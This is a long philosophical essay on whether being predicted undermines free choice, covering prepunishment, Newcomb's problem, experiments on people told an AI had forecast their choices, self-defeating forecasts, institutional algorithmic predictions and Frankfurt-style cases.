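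Stephen Kearns answers that prepunishment is so bizarre that just about anybody can resist it, a claim Smilansky (2008) quotes and disputes in *Prepunishment for compatibilists*. *Pre-punishment, communicative theories of punishment, and compatibilism* offers more of an explanation. On a communicative theory, punishment conveys to offenders that what they did was wrong, and Smith has not done anything yet. Compatibilists can use this theory because it doesn't need determinism to be false.

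In practice, uncertainty would be reason enough to wait until someone commits a crime before punishing them. If the police punished everyone a well-calibrated system rated 95% likely to commit a crime, about five in every hundred would be punished for crimes they would not have committed.

The most obvious objection, though, is that Smith is still innocent. Smilansky thinks compatibilists can't rely on this objection when the crime is certain to happen. *A compatibilist-friendly rejection of prepunishment* (2010) disputes that. Lake reports an earlier argument by Christopher New that refusing to punish people merely because their crimes lie in the future is a baseless bias about time. But guilt seems to depend on what a person has already done, even when it is certain what she will do. A borrower who is certain to repay a loan next week still owes the money today. Similarly, if the hospital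 had been certain at nine o'clock that Ana would say yes, it would still have had to wait until five past for her permission.

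## Is the chooser free in Newcomb's problem?

In a puzzle that the physicist William Newcomb devised in 1960, a forecast determines how much money a player can win, whereas nothing Ana wants depends on the hospital's forecast. Robert Nozick introduced the puzzle to philosophers in a 1969 essay, and they still disagree about what the player should do. Some people also conclude that the player is free to do only what the predictor expects.

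### The two boxes

The player sees an open box with $1,000 in it and a closed box that contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take the closed box alone or take both. (Nozick kept both boxes closed and simply told her about the $1,000. Schmidtz and Wright (2008), in *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory*, open one of them because it makes the puzzle easier to explain.)

Before the game, a predictor with an excellent record forecast her choice. The closed box now contains the million if the predictor expected her to take only that box, and nothing if the predictor expected her to take both. She knows these rules and the predictor's record, but not the forecast. Tossing a coin won't help her, because the predictor leaves the closed box empty for anyone likely to do that.

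| | The predictor expected her to take only the closed box | The predictor expected her to take both |
|---|---|---|
| She takes only the closed box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| She takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

One argument for taking both boxes comes from comparing the payoffs in each column of the table. If the million is in the closed box, taking both gets her $1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000. If it isn't, she gets $1,000 instead of nothing. She is $1,000 better off either way, and nothing she does now will change what is in the closed box. Decision theorists say that taking both boxes *dominates* taking one.

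The argument for taking only the closed box uses the predictor's accuracy. Let p be the probability that the forecast matches her choice, whichever choice she makes. Her expected winnings, given each choice, are:

- closed box only: p × $1,000,000
- both boxes: p × $1,000 + (1 − p) × $1,001,000, which comes to $1,001,000 − p × $1,000,000

If p is the probability that the predictor is right, taking only the closed box is worth more on average than taking both when p × $2,000,000 exceeds $1,001,000, or when p is above 50.05%. Schmidtz and Wright calculate that with a predictor who is right 90% of the time, the closed box alone is worth $900,000 on average and both boxes are worth $101,000.

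The words "whichever choice she makes" matter because a predictor could be right about most players just by expecting everyone to take only the closed box, like the system that predicts a yes from every patient. Anyone who took both boxes would then get $1,001,000.

Nozick argued for taking both boxes. *Reflections on Newcomb's problem* (Gardner, 1974) includes his reply to letters from *Scientific American* readers, in which he repeats a comparison from the essay. A man doesn't know which of two men was his father. One of them died of an inherited disease, and people who inherit the gene for it also tend to be scholarly. The man would rather be an academic than a baseball player, but he leans towards baseball because choosing it would make it less likely that he has the gene. Nozick calls this reasoning "perfectly wild". Becoming an academic would be bad news about the man's genes, but it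 couldn't affect them. Similarly, taking only the closed box is good news about what it contains, but doesn't put anything in it.

Of the first 148 readers who tried to resolve the puzzle, 89 would take only the closed box and 37 would take both. People who take only the closed box can point out that they usually get the million. Those who would take both know this but are not persuaded. David Lewis, one of them, answered that the riches in this game go to irrational people.

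### Does the player have a choice at all?

Advising the player to take one box or two makes sense only if she can do either. Some philosophers doubt that she can. *Divine Foreknowledge and Newcomb's Paradox* (Craig, 1987) quotes Maya Bar-Hillel and Avishai Margalit, who thought the predictor would leave her with only the illusion of free choice, although she would have to behave as if the choice were real. Don Locke thought that if the predictor is absolutely infallible, the player can make only the predicted choice.

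Their case is strongest when the predictor cannot be wrong. If the million is in the box, the argument for taking both boxes compares leaving with $1,000,000 to leaving with $1,001,000. But with such a predictor, nobody leaves with $1,001,000. Each column of the table has only one possible outcome, and the player can no longer change which column she is in, so she seems to have nothing left to decide.

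The predictor's long record of success seems to support the same conclusion. Everyone who takes both boxes wants to find the million in the closed one. If thousands of people have wanted this and none has succeeded, even though each only had to pick up a second box, perhaps none of them was able to.

If the predictor cannot be wrong, though, this is Pike's argument with money in place of the lawn, and it likewise depends on whether past forecasts are beyond our control. The puzzle also doesn't require an infallible predictor. Wolpert and Benford (2010) point out in *What does Newcomb's paradox teach us?* that Nozick asked only for high accuracy, and that Newcomb didn't insist on perfection either. If the predictor is right about 90% of the people who take both boxes, the other 10% do what it predicted they wouldn't do and go home with $1,001,000.

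The argument from a perfect record is harder to answer, but the people in that record did take both boxes, as they had decided to. They just failed to fool the predictor. Someone may keep losing at rock-paper-scissors because her opponent knows her habits, but she still chooses every throw. Perhaps she can't make herself unpredictable. That is a real limitation, and it could cost her money, but it doesn't mean she can't throw "paper". Nozick makes a related point in his reply to the letters. He says it is hard to show that prediction rules out genuine choices when choices seem to be what the predictor predicts.

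One of the letters came from Isaac Asimov, who said he would take both boxes as a vote for free will, even though God would almost certainly have foreseen this and left him with $1,000. But someone who rebels can be as predictable as anyone else. If Asimov's choice was free, defying the predictor did not make it so, and someone who takes only the closed box may be choosing just as freely.

### Could the forecast depend on the choice?

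Craig believes that the choice is real and that the forecast depends on it. In his argument, the predictor is a God who knows what the player will choose. If she were to take both boxes, God would have believed that she would, and the closed box would be empty, so she should take only the closed box. Craig holds that her choice makes God's belief true, much as rain tomorrow would make it true today that it will rain tomorrow, but he denies that it causes the belief backward in time. He approves of James Cargile's remark that the player is free and "just cannot escape being 'seen' making his free choice".

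Much of the dispute is about what the player would have got by choosing differently. Suppose she takes only the closed box and finds the million. To work out what she would have got by taking both boxes, Lewis holds the past fixed, so the million is still there and she gets $1,001,000. Terence Horgan instead holds the predictor's accuracy fixed, so the past is slightly different, the closed box is empty, and she gets $1,000. Horgan eventually called the debate a "hopeless stalemate". Craig thinks Horgan conceded too much, and that the matter is in any case clear when the predictor is an infallible God, because such a God's forecast could not possibly be wrong.

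This answer has an awkward consequence if a friend of the player can see into the closed box from behind. When the friend sees the million, it seems she should hope that the player takes both boxes. Craig replies that a friend who understood the game couldn't hope for this, because she would already know from seeing the million that the player will leave the $1,000 behind. That reply is consistent, but it is still odd that someone who wishes the player well and can see $1,001,000 on the table shouldn't want her to take it all.

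Who is right may not matter much to the question of freedom, because Lewis and Craig can agree that the player is able to take both boxes. They disagree about how much money she would find if she did.

Craig himself distinguishes God from Nozick's original predictor, who doesn't look into the future. The hospital's system doesn't either. Its forecast and Ana's choice are linked only by common causes, so if she had changed her mind at the last minute, the forecast would have been the same.

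A choice could affect a forecast without anything travelling back in time if the predictor ran a complete simulation of the player. The simulated player would see the same boxes and think the same thoughts as the real one. Aaronson explains, in a discussion with readers in *Quantum Computing Since Democritus Lecture 18*, that a player who knows this should allow for the possibility that she is the simulation, whose choice determines what goes into the real box. That gives her a causal reason to take only the closed box, provided that the simulated player cares about the real player's winnings. No current system simulates a person in anything like this detail.

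### Did the player decide before the forecast?

Perhaps the decision that matters comes before the player reaches the boxes. In a variant of the problem, she writes instructions for an assistant who will play for her and cannot depart from them, and the predictor reads the instructions before deciding whether to fill the closed box. Lewis and Craig could both tell her to write "take only the closed box", because what she writes will affect what the predictor does. The assistant then has nothing left to decide. If the predictor instead works by examining the player's brain, her character and way of reasoning settle her choice as the instructions settle the assistant's. On this view, any freedom she has lies in how she came to have that character and way of reasoning.

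Several readers in Gardner's column would try to settle on the closed box alone if the predictor waited until they had begun to consider the problem. If the forecast came before that, they would take both boxes, since their thinking could no longer affect it. Some of those who planned to settle on the closed box hoped to change their minds at the last minute and take both. Nozick comments that they underestimated the predictor.

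This is good advice for someone who expects to play, and it explains why the two sides can agree about what to do beforehand. But it doesn't show that the player has finished deciding when she reaches the boxes. Unlike the assistant, who cannot depart from the instructions, she can still reconsider. A good predictor has to foresee any reconsidering too, but the player still does the thinking herself.

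The view also makes the time of a decision depend on how good the available predictors are. If someone could make the same forecast from the player's school reports, she would have decided at school, and if someone could make it from her parents' genes, she would have decided before she was born. It is hard to believe that when Ana decides about her medical records depends on how early somebody could have guessed her answer.

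### Why 51% accuracy is enough

The puzzle arises even if the predictor is only slightly better than chance. Suppose the player's friend makes the forecast and is right 51% of the time, whichever choice the player makes. The closed box alone is then worth $510,000 on average, and both boxes are worth $491,000. The two arguments still support opposite choices, although few people would say that the friend has taken away the player's freedom. The digital twins that correctly predicted 62% to 63% of yes-or-no answers would also be accurate enough for Newcomb's game if they predicted both choices equally well.

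If the open box holds an amount S and the closed box may hold a larger amount L, taking only the closed box has the higher expected value when the predictor's accuracy is above (L + S) ÷ 2L. With $1,000 in the open box and a closed prize of $2,000 instead of a million, the threshold would be $3,000 ÷ $4,000, or 75%. A player who goes by expected value and faces a predictor with 60% accuracy should therefore take only the closed box when it may contain a million, and both boxes when it may contain $2,000. This difference in what she should do comes only from the size of the prize, which can hardly affect whether she is free.

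Better-than-chance prediction rules out free choice if "free" means statistically independent of the forecast, which is one thing people might mean by it. Suppose a predictor is right about 60% of the people who make each choice. Then 60% of the players who take only the closed box were predicted to do so, but so were 40% of those who take both. If choices were independent of forecasts, the two percentages would be equal.

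According to Wolpert and Benford, the argument for taking both boxes assumes that the player can set the probability of each choice independently of the prediction, while the argument for taking one box assumes that the predictor's accuracy stays the same whatever she does. For almost any level of accuracy, these assumptions conflict. In their view, the two arguments are about different games, and the paradox disappears once we specify which game the player is in.

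Nozick's example of the inherited disease suggests that people who take both boxes need only a weaker assumption. In the example, a man's choice of career is statistically linked to his genes but doesn't affect them. Players can likewise accept that their choices are linked to the predictions, as long as choosing doesn't change what is in the box.

Statistical independence would also be a strange thing to want from freedom. Ana's answer is linked to her father's illness because she cares about him. She would have to ignore everything she already cared about to make her answer independent of everything a predictor could know about her.

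### What people do when they think an AI has predicted them

Recent experiments show that people can take a machine's forecast seriously without evidence that it is accurate. *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (Naito and Shirado, 2026) reports four online studies with 1,305 participants. Three of them used a small version of Newcomb's game, with a guaranteed $1 in Box A and either $3 or nothing in Box B. The researchers told some participants that an AI system had already predicted their choice and that Box B contained $3 only if it had predicted that they would take Box B alone. They told others that a random device had determined the contents. They didn't tell anyone how accurate the AI was, and they had in fact fixed the "predictions" in advance without using an AI.

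| Study | Share giving up the sure reward with no predictor | Share giving it up with an AI "prediction" |
|---|---|---|
| Study 1 (200 people) | 26% | 41% |
| Study 2, no interaction beforehand (601 people in the whole study) | 15.3% | 45.0% |
| Study 2, interaction beforehand | 15.3% | 42.0% |
| Study 3, imagined situations (303 people) | 10.6% | 26.7% |

Across the first two studies, believing that an AI had made a prediction multiplied the odds of taking only Box B by 3.39 (95% confidence interval 2.45 to 4.70). The odds are the number of people who took only Box B divided by the number who didn't, so this doesn't mean that 3.39 times as many people took only Box B. Some participants in the second study first answered questions from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 about an expensive purchase and their attitude to luck, then read a message from it saying that it knew what they would do next. The chat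 made no detectable difference.

The third study replaced the boxes with stories. In one, a company has already made its final decision about whether to offer the participant a job, based on a prediction of whether she will pursue interviews elsewhere, and she must decide whether to accept an interview with another company. The other stories were about claiming a free mobile-data coupon and applying for tasks on a freelancing site. When a human expert had made the prediction, 36.6% of participants gave up the extra opportunity, more than when an AI had made it, so the effect is not limited to AI predictions.

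The participants who took only Box B may not have reasoned like the majority of Gardner's readers, because the stakes were different. With $1 and $3, Box B alone is worth more on average only if the AI is right more than (3 + 1) ÷ 6, or two thirds, of the time. Participants in the second study guessed, on average, that it would be right about 62% of the time. At that accuracy, Box B alone is worth $1.86 and both boxes are worth $2.14. Someone who accepted that estimate should have taken both boxes on either argument.

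People who took only Box B and people who took both boxes gave similar estimates of the AI's accuracy, which suggests that the average doesn't hide a group who took only Box B because they thought the AI was very accurate. Naito and Shirado suggest that the two groups differed in whether they treated their own choice as evidence of what the AI had predicted. A statistical model that mixes this kind of reasoning with ordinary causal reasoning fitted the choices best. But it gave only an 82.6% probability that the AI made people more likely to reason this way, which the researchers acknowledge isn't decisive.

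Some participants were probably confused, even though everyone had passed a comprehension check. A few said they had expected the AI to predict a cautious choice, so they did the opposite and took only Box B. If they were right about the prediction, Box B was empty and they got nothing. Between 15% and 26% of people gave up the dollar even with the random device, where neither argument supports doing so.

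Naito and Shirado calculate that giving up the guaranteed dollar reduced participants' earnings by 10.7% to 42.9%. The lower figure assumes that the AI always predicts one box and the higher figure that it always predicts two, so in both cases the prediction is unrelated to what the person chooses. If the AI had really predicted choices with 90% accuracy, people who took only Box B would have averaged $2.70 and people who took both boxes would have averaged $1.30.

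In the final study, 201 people played five rounds and learned the forecast after each one. For about half of them the forecast was always "Box B only", and for the others it was always "both boxes". In the "both boxes" group, the share taking only Box B fell to 30.6% by the last round, still twice the share with the random device in the earlier study. In the "Box B only" group it hardly changed. As a result, the overall accuracy of the forecasts rose from 50.7% to 59.2%, although the forecasts stayed the same. Naito and Shirado call this a self-fulfilling prophecy. At least part of the explanation may be simpler, since people who kept finding Box B empty had a good reason to start taking the dollar. The feedback could also mislead people, because someone in the "Box B only" group who took only Box B every time would have seen the AI get all five forecasts right, with no way of knowing that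 it would have made the same forecasts for anybody.

These experiments didn't actually predict anyone's choices, so they can't show whether accurate prediction makes people less free. They do show that telling people their choices have been predicted can change what they choose. The participants' general beliefs about free will and determinism had no detectable connection with their choices, so a belief that everything is determined doesn't by itself explain why some gave up the dollar. Naito and Shirado say that the participants were objectively free to choose the option that paid more, but that believing in the AI's authority narrowed the futures they considered.

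If that made the participants less free, it was most likely because the researchers had misled them about the boxes. Misrepresenting an option is one of Pettit's three ways of hindering it. A real forecast that nobody mentioned to them, like the hospital's forecast about Ana, would not have affected their reasoning.

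## Can a person still decide after learning what they are predicted to do?

So far nobody has told Ana about the forecast. Suppose the hospital now displays it above the buttons: "We predict that you will say yes." If she dislikes being predictable, she can press "no", and the forecast will be wrong because she saw it.

### The forecast that defeats itself

A simple machine can do the same. Ismael (2019), in *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences*, describes a box with a red light and a green light. When someone enters a prediction of which light the box will flash, it flashes the other one, so nobody can enter a correct prediction. An engineer could easily build this "counterpredictive device", and nothing in it has to be random.

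Now suppose Ana has resolved to do the opposite of whatever she is told she will do. An announced prediction P is correct only if it matches her answer A (P = A), but she makes sure that it doesn't (A = not-P). Any prediction announced to her will therefore be wrong, even if it comes from a faster computer or better data about her.

This looks like a problem for determinism, which seems to imply that a predictor who knew enough could work out Ana's answer. Michael Scriven wrote about the puzzle in 1965 and thought it showed an essential unpredictability in human behaviour.

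Other people can still predict Ana easily. An engineer who knows about her resolution, and knows that the screen will show "yes", can write "she will refuse" on a piece of paper, keep it in his pocket, and be right. Her refusal may be completely determined. But nobody can predict her answer correctly if they have to show her the prediction first.

Ismael explains this as interference. A predictor who has to reveal its forecast becomes one of the causes of the thing it is forecasting. It would have to predict its own prediction, revise the forecast in light of that, and then start again. She compares this to asking an oracle whether the answer it is about to display is "no". Neither "yes" nor "no" would be a correct answer. (The light-cone limit rules out a predictor with complete knowledge anyway, but Ana could defeat any announcement without it.)

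A disclosed forecast can still be correct if the person doesn't respond by making it false. There are only four ways to respond to a yes-or-no forecast:

| Ana's response | Her answer if she sees "yes" | Her answer if she sees "no" | Correct announcements |
|---|---|---|---|
| She agrees regardless | Yes | Yes | "Yes" |
| She refuses regardless | No | No | "No" |
| She goes along with the forecast | Yes | No | Either |
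| She does the opposite | No | Yes | Neither |

If Ana goes along with whatever forecast the hospital shows her, the forecast will be right, but its accuracy won't show that the hospital knows anything about her.

Forecasts about crowds can more easily stay accurate after people hear them. Ismael mentions that published election forecasts influence who turns out to vote. Suppose some people feel less needed when many others are helping, so the percentage of the hospital's patients who agree is 90 minus half the percentage it announces. If the hospital announces 80%, only 50% will agree, but if it announces 60%, 60% will. Whenever the result changes smoothly with the announcement, at least one figure will come true.

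Ismael thinks that our ability to override any prediction revealed to us helps explain why we think we are free, and is a good candidate for the sense in which we are free. It can't be the whole explanation, because the box with two lights has the same ability and doesn't decide anything. A person who always did the opposite of what was predicted would also be easy to control, since the hospital could get her to agree just by displaying "no".

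Stefan Rummens and Stefaan Cuypers, whose work Ismael discusses, use the puzzle to argue that people can have "take-it-or-leave-it control" over revealed predictions even in a deterministic world. This kind of control seems more relevant to whether a choice is free. If Ana learned that the system predicted she would say yes because patients like her rarely refuse a doctor anything, she might reconsider why she was agreeing. She might then refuse, or find that she still wanted to help.

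### Deciding what one already expects to do

Suppose Ana believes the forecast and has no wish to defy it. Some philosophers, influenced by Kant, think that she can't then decide, at least while she keeps the forecast in mind. On their view, predicting and deciding belong to different standpoints. Someone predicting treats a person's future as something to find out about, while someone deciding treats it as open, so Ana can't sensibly decide something she already regards as certain.

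Hieronymi (2026), in *Prediction and Decision*, agrees that a prediction can't replace a decision. In her example, neuroscientists implant a chip that lets them control a volunteer's thoughts, and tell her they will send her for a walk at lunchtime. She believes them, so she predicts that she will walk. But her evidence is about whether she *will* walk, which is a different question from whether *to* walk. To walk intentionally, she still has to decide to, and she will do so because of something that seems to her to count in favour of walking.

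However, Hieronymi denies that a person must forget the answer to one question while she considers the other. She distinguishes an outcome that is certain from one that is impervious to a person's decisions. Suppose someone has a genetic condition with a 30% chance of becoming a terminal illness, and nothing she decides will change that chance. The outcome is uncertain, but because it is impervious to her decisions, it makes no sense for her to decide whether to fall ill. In what Hieronymi calls the happy cases, the outcome is certain but not impervious. For example, a person is sure she will marry her partner because she is sure she will decide to.

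Hieronymi answers the objection that such a person must have already decided, and is certain because of that decision, with a case in which the certainty comes from somebody else. A woman is confident that she will adopt a child because her best friend is confident of it and she trusts her friend's judgement. But the decision is complicated, and she doesn't yet see the reasons as her friend expects her to. As she works through them and comes to favour adoption, she doesn't have to put the prediction out of her mind. If anything, she becomes more convinced that her friend knows her well.

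This reply seems right about the friend, but it conflicts with a common account of deliberation. Caruso (2020), in *On the Compatibility of Rational Deliberation and Determinism*, adopts Derk Pereboom's condition that a person can deliberate rationally about an action only if she is not certain whether she will do it. Hieronymi's woman might be certain what she will do and still have much to think through. If she stopped because the answer was already certain, she would never reach the decision her friend predicted, which is a reason to think the condition is too strict. The dispute hardly matters in the hospital, though, because systems that predict people are wrong too often for Ana to be certain, so she can deliberate on either account.

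### What a forecast about oneself is good for

Even if Ana can decide after seeing the forecast, it isn't obvious how she should use it. White's *Self-Prediction In Practical Reasoning* discusses an argument by Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi that knowing how likely you are to make a choice doesn't help you make it. Suppose a man in bed thinks he will probably stay there, and treats this as a reason to get up. If the reason persuades him, he is no longer likely to stay in bed, so he loses his reason to get up. It makes no more sense for him to treat the probability as a reason to stay, because whether he stays is still up to him. Similarly, "you will probably say yes" gives Ana no reason to say yes.

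White points out that the argument applies only to the choice a person is making now. Forecasts of her later choices can matter a great deal. In his example, someone would like to call her mother on Mother's Day, but she knows from experience that she will probably say something cruel. White thinks she arguably shouldn't call, and suggests an email instead. Berislav Marušić objects that people who predict their own conduct this way evade responsibility, since they treat something that is up to them as if it weren't. White replies that she can expect to be cruel and still accept that the cruelty would be her own doing.

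White does think there is a limit. In one example, Pierre is bad at keeping secrets and expects to betray a friend's confidence eventually, so he does it now, when it will make him popular. White objects that Pierre is using a flaw in his character to get a benefit he would have to give up if he were a better friend. White and Hieronymi agree that it would be different if Pierre told the secret now only because he would otherwise let it out when it would do far more damage.

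A forecast could be useful to Ana if the research programme also wanted her to fill in a questionnaire every year. If the system predicted that she would give up after the first one, and an incomplete set was useless to the researchers, she would have a reason to decline or to ask for reminders. But if she had already promised to fill them in, she couldn't excuse skipping the first by saying that she was going to break her promise anyway.

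### Deliberating when the outcome is already settled

Someone might accept all this about forecasts and still think deliberation is pointless if earlier causes have settled what she will do. In *Deliberating in the presence of manipulation*, Cohen argues that a person can't deliberate rationally while believing that earlier causes have settled her choice. In Cohen's example, Betty can press a left button to get $1,000 or a right button to give it to the charity Oxfam. She believes that neuroscientists have tossed a coin and will make her slightly more or slightly less selfish as she decides, depending on the result. If they make her more selfish, she will press the left button, and otherwise the right. She doesn't know how the coin landed.

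Cohen thinks Betty is like Alex, who is watching billiards on television. Alex can't affect the next shot, so he can't rationally deliberate about which ball will go in. Cohen then changes Betty's story in steps. In the first version, the neuroscientists program her at birth. In the second, her community's training determines how she reasons, and in the third, she is an ordinary person in a deterministic world. He sees no relevant difference between any of these and the original story, and concludes that people who believe in determinism can't deliberate rationally either.

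Caruso replies that he believes in determinism and still deliberated rationally that morning about what to wear. He thinks Betty can deliberate too, because the causes of her pressing a button work through her own decision, whereas Alex's decisions have no effect on the billiard balls.

That difference is real, but it may not be enough to refute Cohen's claim about Betty. Her decision is part of the causal chain, but on Cohen's description the coin toss settles which button she presses even if she judges that the other one would be better. Ordinary determinism doesn't make a person's judgement irrelevant in this way. Even if earlier causes fixed Ana's yes, they did so through her thoughts about her privacy and her father, and she would have refused if she had judged her privacy more important. It therefore seems possible to agree with Cohen about Betty without accepting his conclusion about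 everyone else, although Caruso thinks we must accept both or neither. In Hieronymi's terms, the button Betty presses is uncertain to her but impervious to her judgement, while Ana's answer depends on her judgement even if she already knows what it will be.

### When institutions act on forecasts

In *If AI Is Predicting Your Future, Are You Still Free?*, the Oxford philosopher Carissa Véliz discusses forecasts that other people use. She describes algorithms that infer from past data whether somebody will change jobs, fall ill, commit a crime or crash a car. According to IE University's summary of the essay, being able to defy the odds is part of being human, and algorithmic predictions undermine that ability. According to *The Fight for the Future*, The Creative Process' introduction to an interview with Véliz, forecasts can also determine someone's place on a transplant waiting list or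 whether she gets emergency care, and nobody asks her permission or tells her about them.

Suppose a bank's system estimates that Ana has a 30% chance of repaying a loan, and the bank turns her down. If the system is well calibrated, about 30 of every 100 applicants with her score would repay if they got the loan. Those 30 would do what the system rated unlikely without proving it wrong. By refusing all 100, the bank denies them the chance to repay and never learns which applicants would have done so.

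But Ana loses the option of repaying a loan because the bank refuses her, not because it makes a forecast. If the bank ignored the forecast and lent her the money, she could still repay it. If it had rejected her by drawing lots, she would have lost the same option without any prediction. Véliz could fairly answer that forecasts give institutions a motive to turn people away, and that if every bank uses the same system, Ana will be refused everywhere. This makes the practice more worrying, but the harm still comes from what the banks do. Nor is every refusal wrong, since a bank may reasonably decline to make a loan that it expects to lose. The objection has to be that institutions shouldn't close some options, perhaps including emergency care, because of a forecast.

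An essay in The Economist (2026) argues that predicting people as if they were the weather treats them as inert objects, not as agents who have a say in their future. This complaint doesn't depend on anyone losing options. It can't be true of all prediction, because an old friend who would have bet on Ana saying yes may be thinking about exactly the reasons she has. It fits much better when an institution stops asking people for their decisions and treats evidence about what a person *will* decide as if it were her decision.

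### Hidden and disclosed forecasts

Next Big Idea Club's *The Future Is Too Important to Leave to the Algorithms*, which presents ideas from Véliz's book *Prophecy*, advises people who hear a forecast about themselves to ask who benefits if they believe it, and then to comply with it or defy it. Ana can follow this advice only if she knows about the forecast. She might happen to prove a hidden forecast wrong by refusing, but she can't set out to defy it.

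A hidden forecast can't influence Ana's answer, but once the hospital displays it, she may read "We predict that you will say yes" as a polite way of telling her what the doctors want. In the experiments with Newcomb's game, telling people that an AI had predicted their choice changed what many of them chose, although there the supposed prediction also determined the prize. If the message persuades Ana to agree, the forecast has helped cause the answer it predicted.

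The hospital could avoid this by showing Ana the forecast after she has answered. That justifies withholding the forecast's content for a few minutes, but not hiding the fact that the system makes forecasts or how the hospital uses them. The Economist complains that people can't contest the verdicts of algorithms without clearly defined criteria. A patient whom a forecast has moved down a transplant list will find it even harder to contest if she doesn't know it exists.

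## Is a choice free if the predictor would have stepped in to change it?

The predictor would have stepped in to stop Ana from refusing, but it foresaw that she would agree and did nothing. She agreed for her own reasons, yet it seems she couldn't have answered differently.

Before 1969, most philosophers would have concluded that she wasn't responsible for her answer. They accepted the principle of alternative possibilities, under which a person is morally responsible for an act only if she could have done otherwise. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility and the Principle of Alternative Possibilities* (2020), people on both sides of the dispute about determinism usually took the principle for granted. In 1969, Frankfurt tried to refute it with a counterexample.

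If responsibility does not require alternatives, incompatibilists lose a familiar argument, which says that determinism takes away responsibility by taking away alternatives. But Frankfurt did not try to prove that people can be responsible in a deterministic world, and Fischer's *Responsibility and Control* (1982) argues that an incompatibilist can accept his point.

### Jones and Black

Frankfurt starts by arguing that a threat excuses someone only if it explains what he did, even if it leaves him no alternative. In one example, Jones has already decided to do something when someone threatens him with a terrible penalty unless he does it. Jones would have given in to the threat, but he acts entirely on his earlier decision. Frankfurt thinks Jones is as responsible as he would have been without the threat.

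A critic could say that Jones was still able to defy the threat and accept the penalty. So Frankfurt adds a man called Black, who wants Jones to perform a certain action but prefers not to reveal himself unnecessarily. Black waits until Jones is about to decide. If it is clear that Jones will decide on something else, Black will make sure that Jones decides to do what Black wants, and does it. Black might use a potion, hypnosis or direct control of Jones's brain. Frankfurt lets readers choose any method they think would deprive Jones of the ability to do otherwise. But Jones decides for his own reasons to do what Black wants, so Black never intervenes.

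Frankfurt concludes that Jones is just as responsible as he would have been if Black hadn't been there. Without Black, Jones would have had the same thoughts and made the same decision. Black's presence doesn't help explain what Jones did, so Frankfurt sees no reason for it to excuse him. (Neil Levy objects that even an intervener who does nothing can change which capacities a person has.) Frankfurt would replace the principle with a narrower one, that a person is not responsible for an act if he did it *only because* he could not have done otherwise.

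The case works without a villain. Frankfurt says a machine programmed to do what Black does could take his place, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the everyday example of a driving instructor with a second set of controls. A learner turns right, as the instructor wants, but the instructor would have turned the car right if the learner had tried to go any other way.

But the learner could at least have *decided* to turn left. Locke's example of a man who happily stays in a room, unaware that someone has locked the door, has the same weakness. The man could have decided to leave and tried the handle. Black can control the decision as well as the act. To have the same control, the standby intervener would have to be able to stop Ana from deciding to refuse, not just disable the "no" button.

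### Why Black has to be a predictor

Black can't wait until Jones has decided, because Jones might decide on something else, which would show that he was able to decide otherwise. But if Black steps in earlier, he causes the decision himself, and Jones isn't responsible for it. Black can guarantee the result without interfering only if he can tell in advance that Jones will make the desired decision on his own.

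To know whether to step in, Black needs a prior sign, an observable event before the choice that lets him predict what Jones will choose. Frankfurt suggests a twitch. Jones has often had the same two options, and his face has always twitched when he was about to choose the first and never when he was about to choose the second. If Black wants Jones to choose the first option and sees the twitch, he can leave Jones alone.

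### Flickers of freedom

Black reacts to a sign, Jones's twitch, which presumably might not have occurred. Some philosophers reply to Frankfurt that Jones therefore had an alternative, if only a small one. Fischer calls such alternatives "flickers of freedom" and argues that they are not robust enough to explain why Jones is responsible. A twitch isn't something Jones does, and without it Black would have taken over.

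A better reply is that Jones could have avoided doing the act *on his own*, which Frankfurt says is "in a way up to him". *Three Recent Frankfurt Cases* (Lockie, 2014) explains why this might matter. In its example, a woman shoots someone, and a neuroscientist would have made her finger pull the trigger if she hadn't been about to decide to shoot. The victim would have died either way, but the woman could have avoided murdering him. Fischer's side answers that if the neuroscientist had stepped in, she would have been only a puppet and wouldn't have done anything, and it is hard to see how that possibility could make her responsible for what she actually did.

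Lockie's distinction matters when deciding whom to blame, since a woman whose finger someone else moved would be innocent. It would be less help to a patient who wanted to refuse. If the standby intervener had overridden her, she could truthfully say that the yes wasn't her doing, but the hospital would still have it on record as hers.

Other defenders of the principle say that Jones keeps his general ability to choose otherwise. A man stranded in the wilderness still knows how to drive, even with no car for miles. In the same sense, Ana still knows how to refuse, since a device that does nothing can't make her forget. But a person who complains that she couldn't refuse usually means that she couldn't refuse there and then, so pointing to her general ability doesn't answer the complaint.

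Some compatibilists don't rely on Frankfurt's argument either. One says in *Freedom, Foreknowledge, and the Principle of Alternate Possibilities* that Frankfurt's stories shouldn't change the mind of anyone who starts from the common-sense view that responsibility requires the ability to do otherwise.

### The dilemma about the sign

Robert Kane, David Widerker and Carl Ginet raised what many consider the most serious objection. They ask whether the prior sign guarantees Jones's choice.

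If the twitch guarantees Jones's choice, something that happened before the choice determined it. Incompatibilists won't agree that Jones is responsible for a determined choice, so the example assumes what it was supposed to help prove. If the twitch doesn't guarantee the choice, Jones can still change his mind after Black has seen the twitch and decided not to intervene. Jones could then have chosen otherwise, so the example doesn't refute the principle that responsibility requires alternatives.

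Kane and the others may well have saved the principle from Frankfurt's original story. But their objection gives no reason to think that the standby intervener makes Ana less free than the witness does. If the sign guarantees her yes because earlier causes determine it, those causes would determine it with the witness too. If the sign leaves her answer open, she could have refused, and the intervener would have failed to prevent it. The intervener itself threatens her freedom only if it can rule out every alternative without her choice being determined. Several of Frankfurt's defenders have tried to construct such a case, but to show that the person in it would still be responsible.

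### Three cases without a guaranteeing sign

Alfred Mele and David Robb describe a case in which Black doesn't rely on a sign of what Jones will decide. He starts a process in Jones's brain that will cause a particular decision at a set moment, unless Jones makes the same decision on his own at that moment. The process doesn't affect Jones's deliberation. Jones does decide on his own, so the process never causes the decision, but it ensures that he couldn't have decided otherwise. The difficulty is explaining what would happen if Jones started to make a different decision at that moment. For Black's process to cause its decision instead, it must also have neutralised whatever in Jones's brain would have produced the different one.

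David Hunt's case consists entirely of such barriers. Every path in Jones's brain that could have led to a different decision is blocked, but his thinking happens to take the open path and never runs into a barrier. He is like someone who walks down a corridor without trying the locked side doors. Critics reply that if the structures in Jones's brain leave only one possible outcome, they seem to determine it. Hunt can say that the barriers don't push Jones toward his decision, but this won't satisfy an incompatibilist who thinks a choice is determined whenever the past leaves only one possibility.

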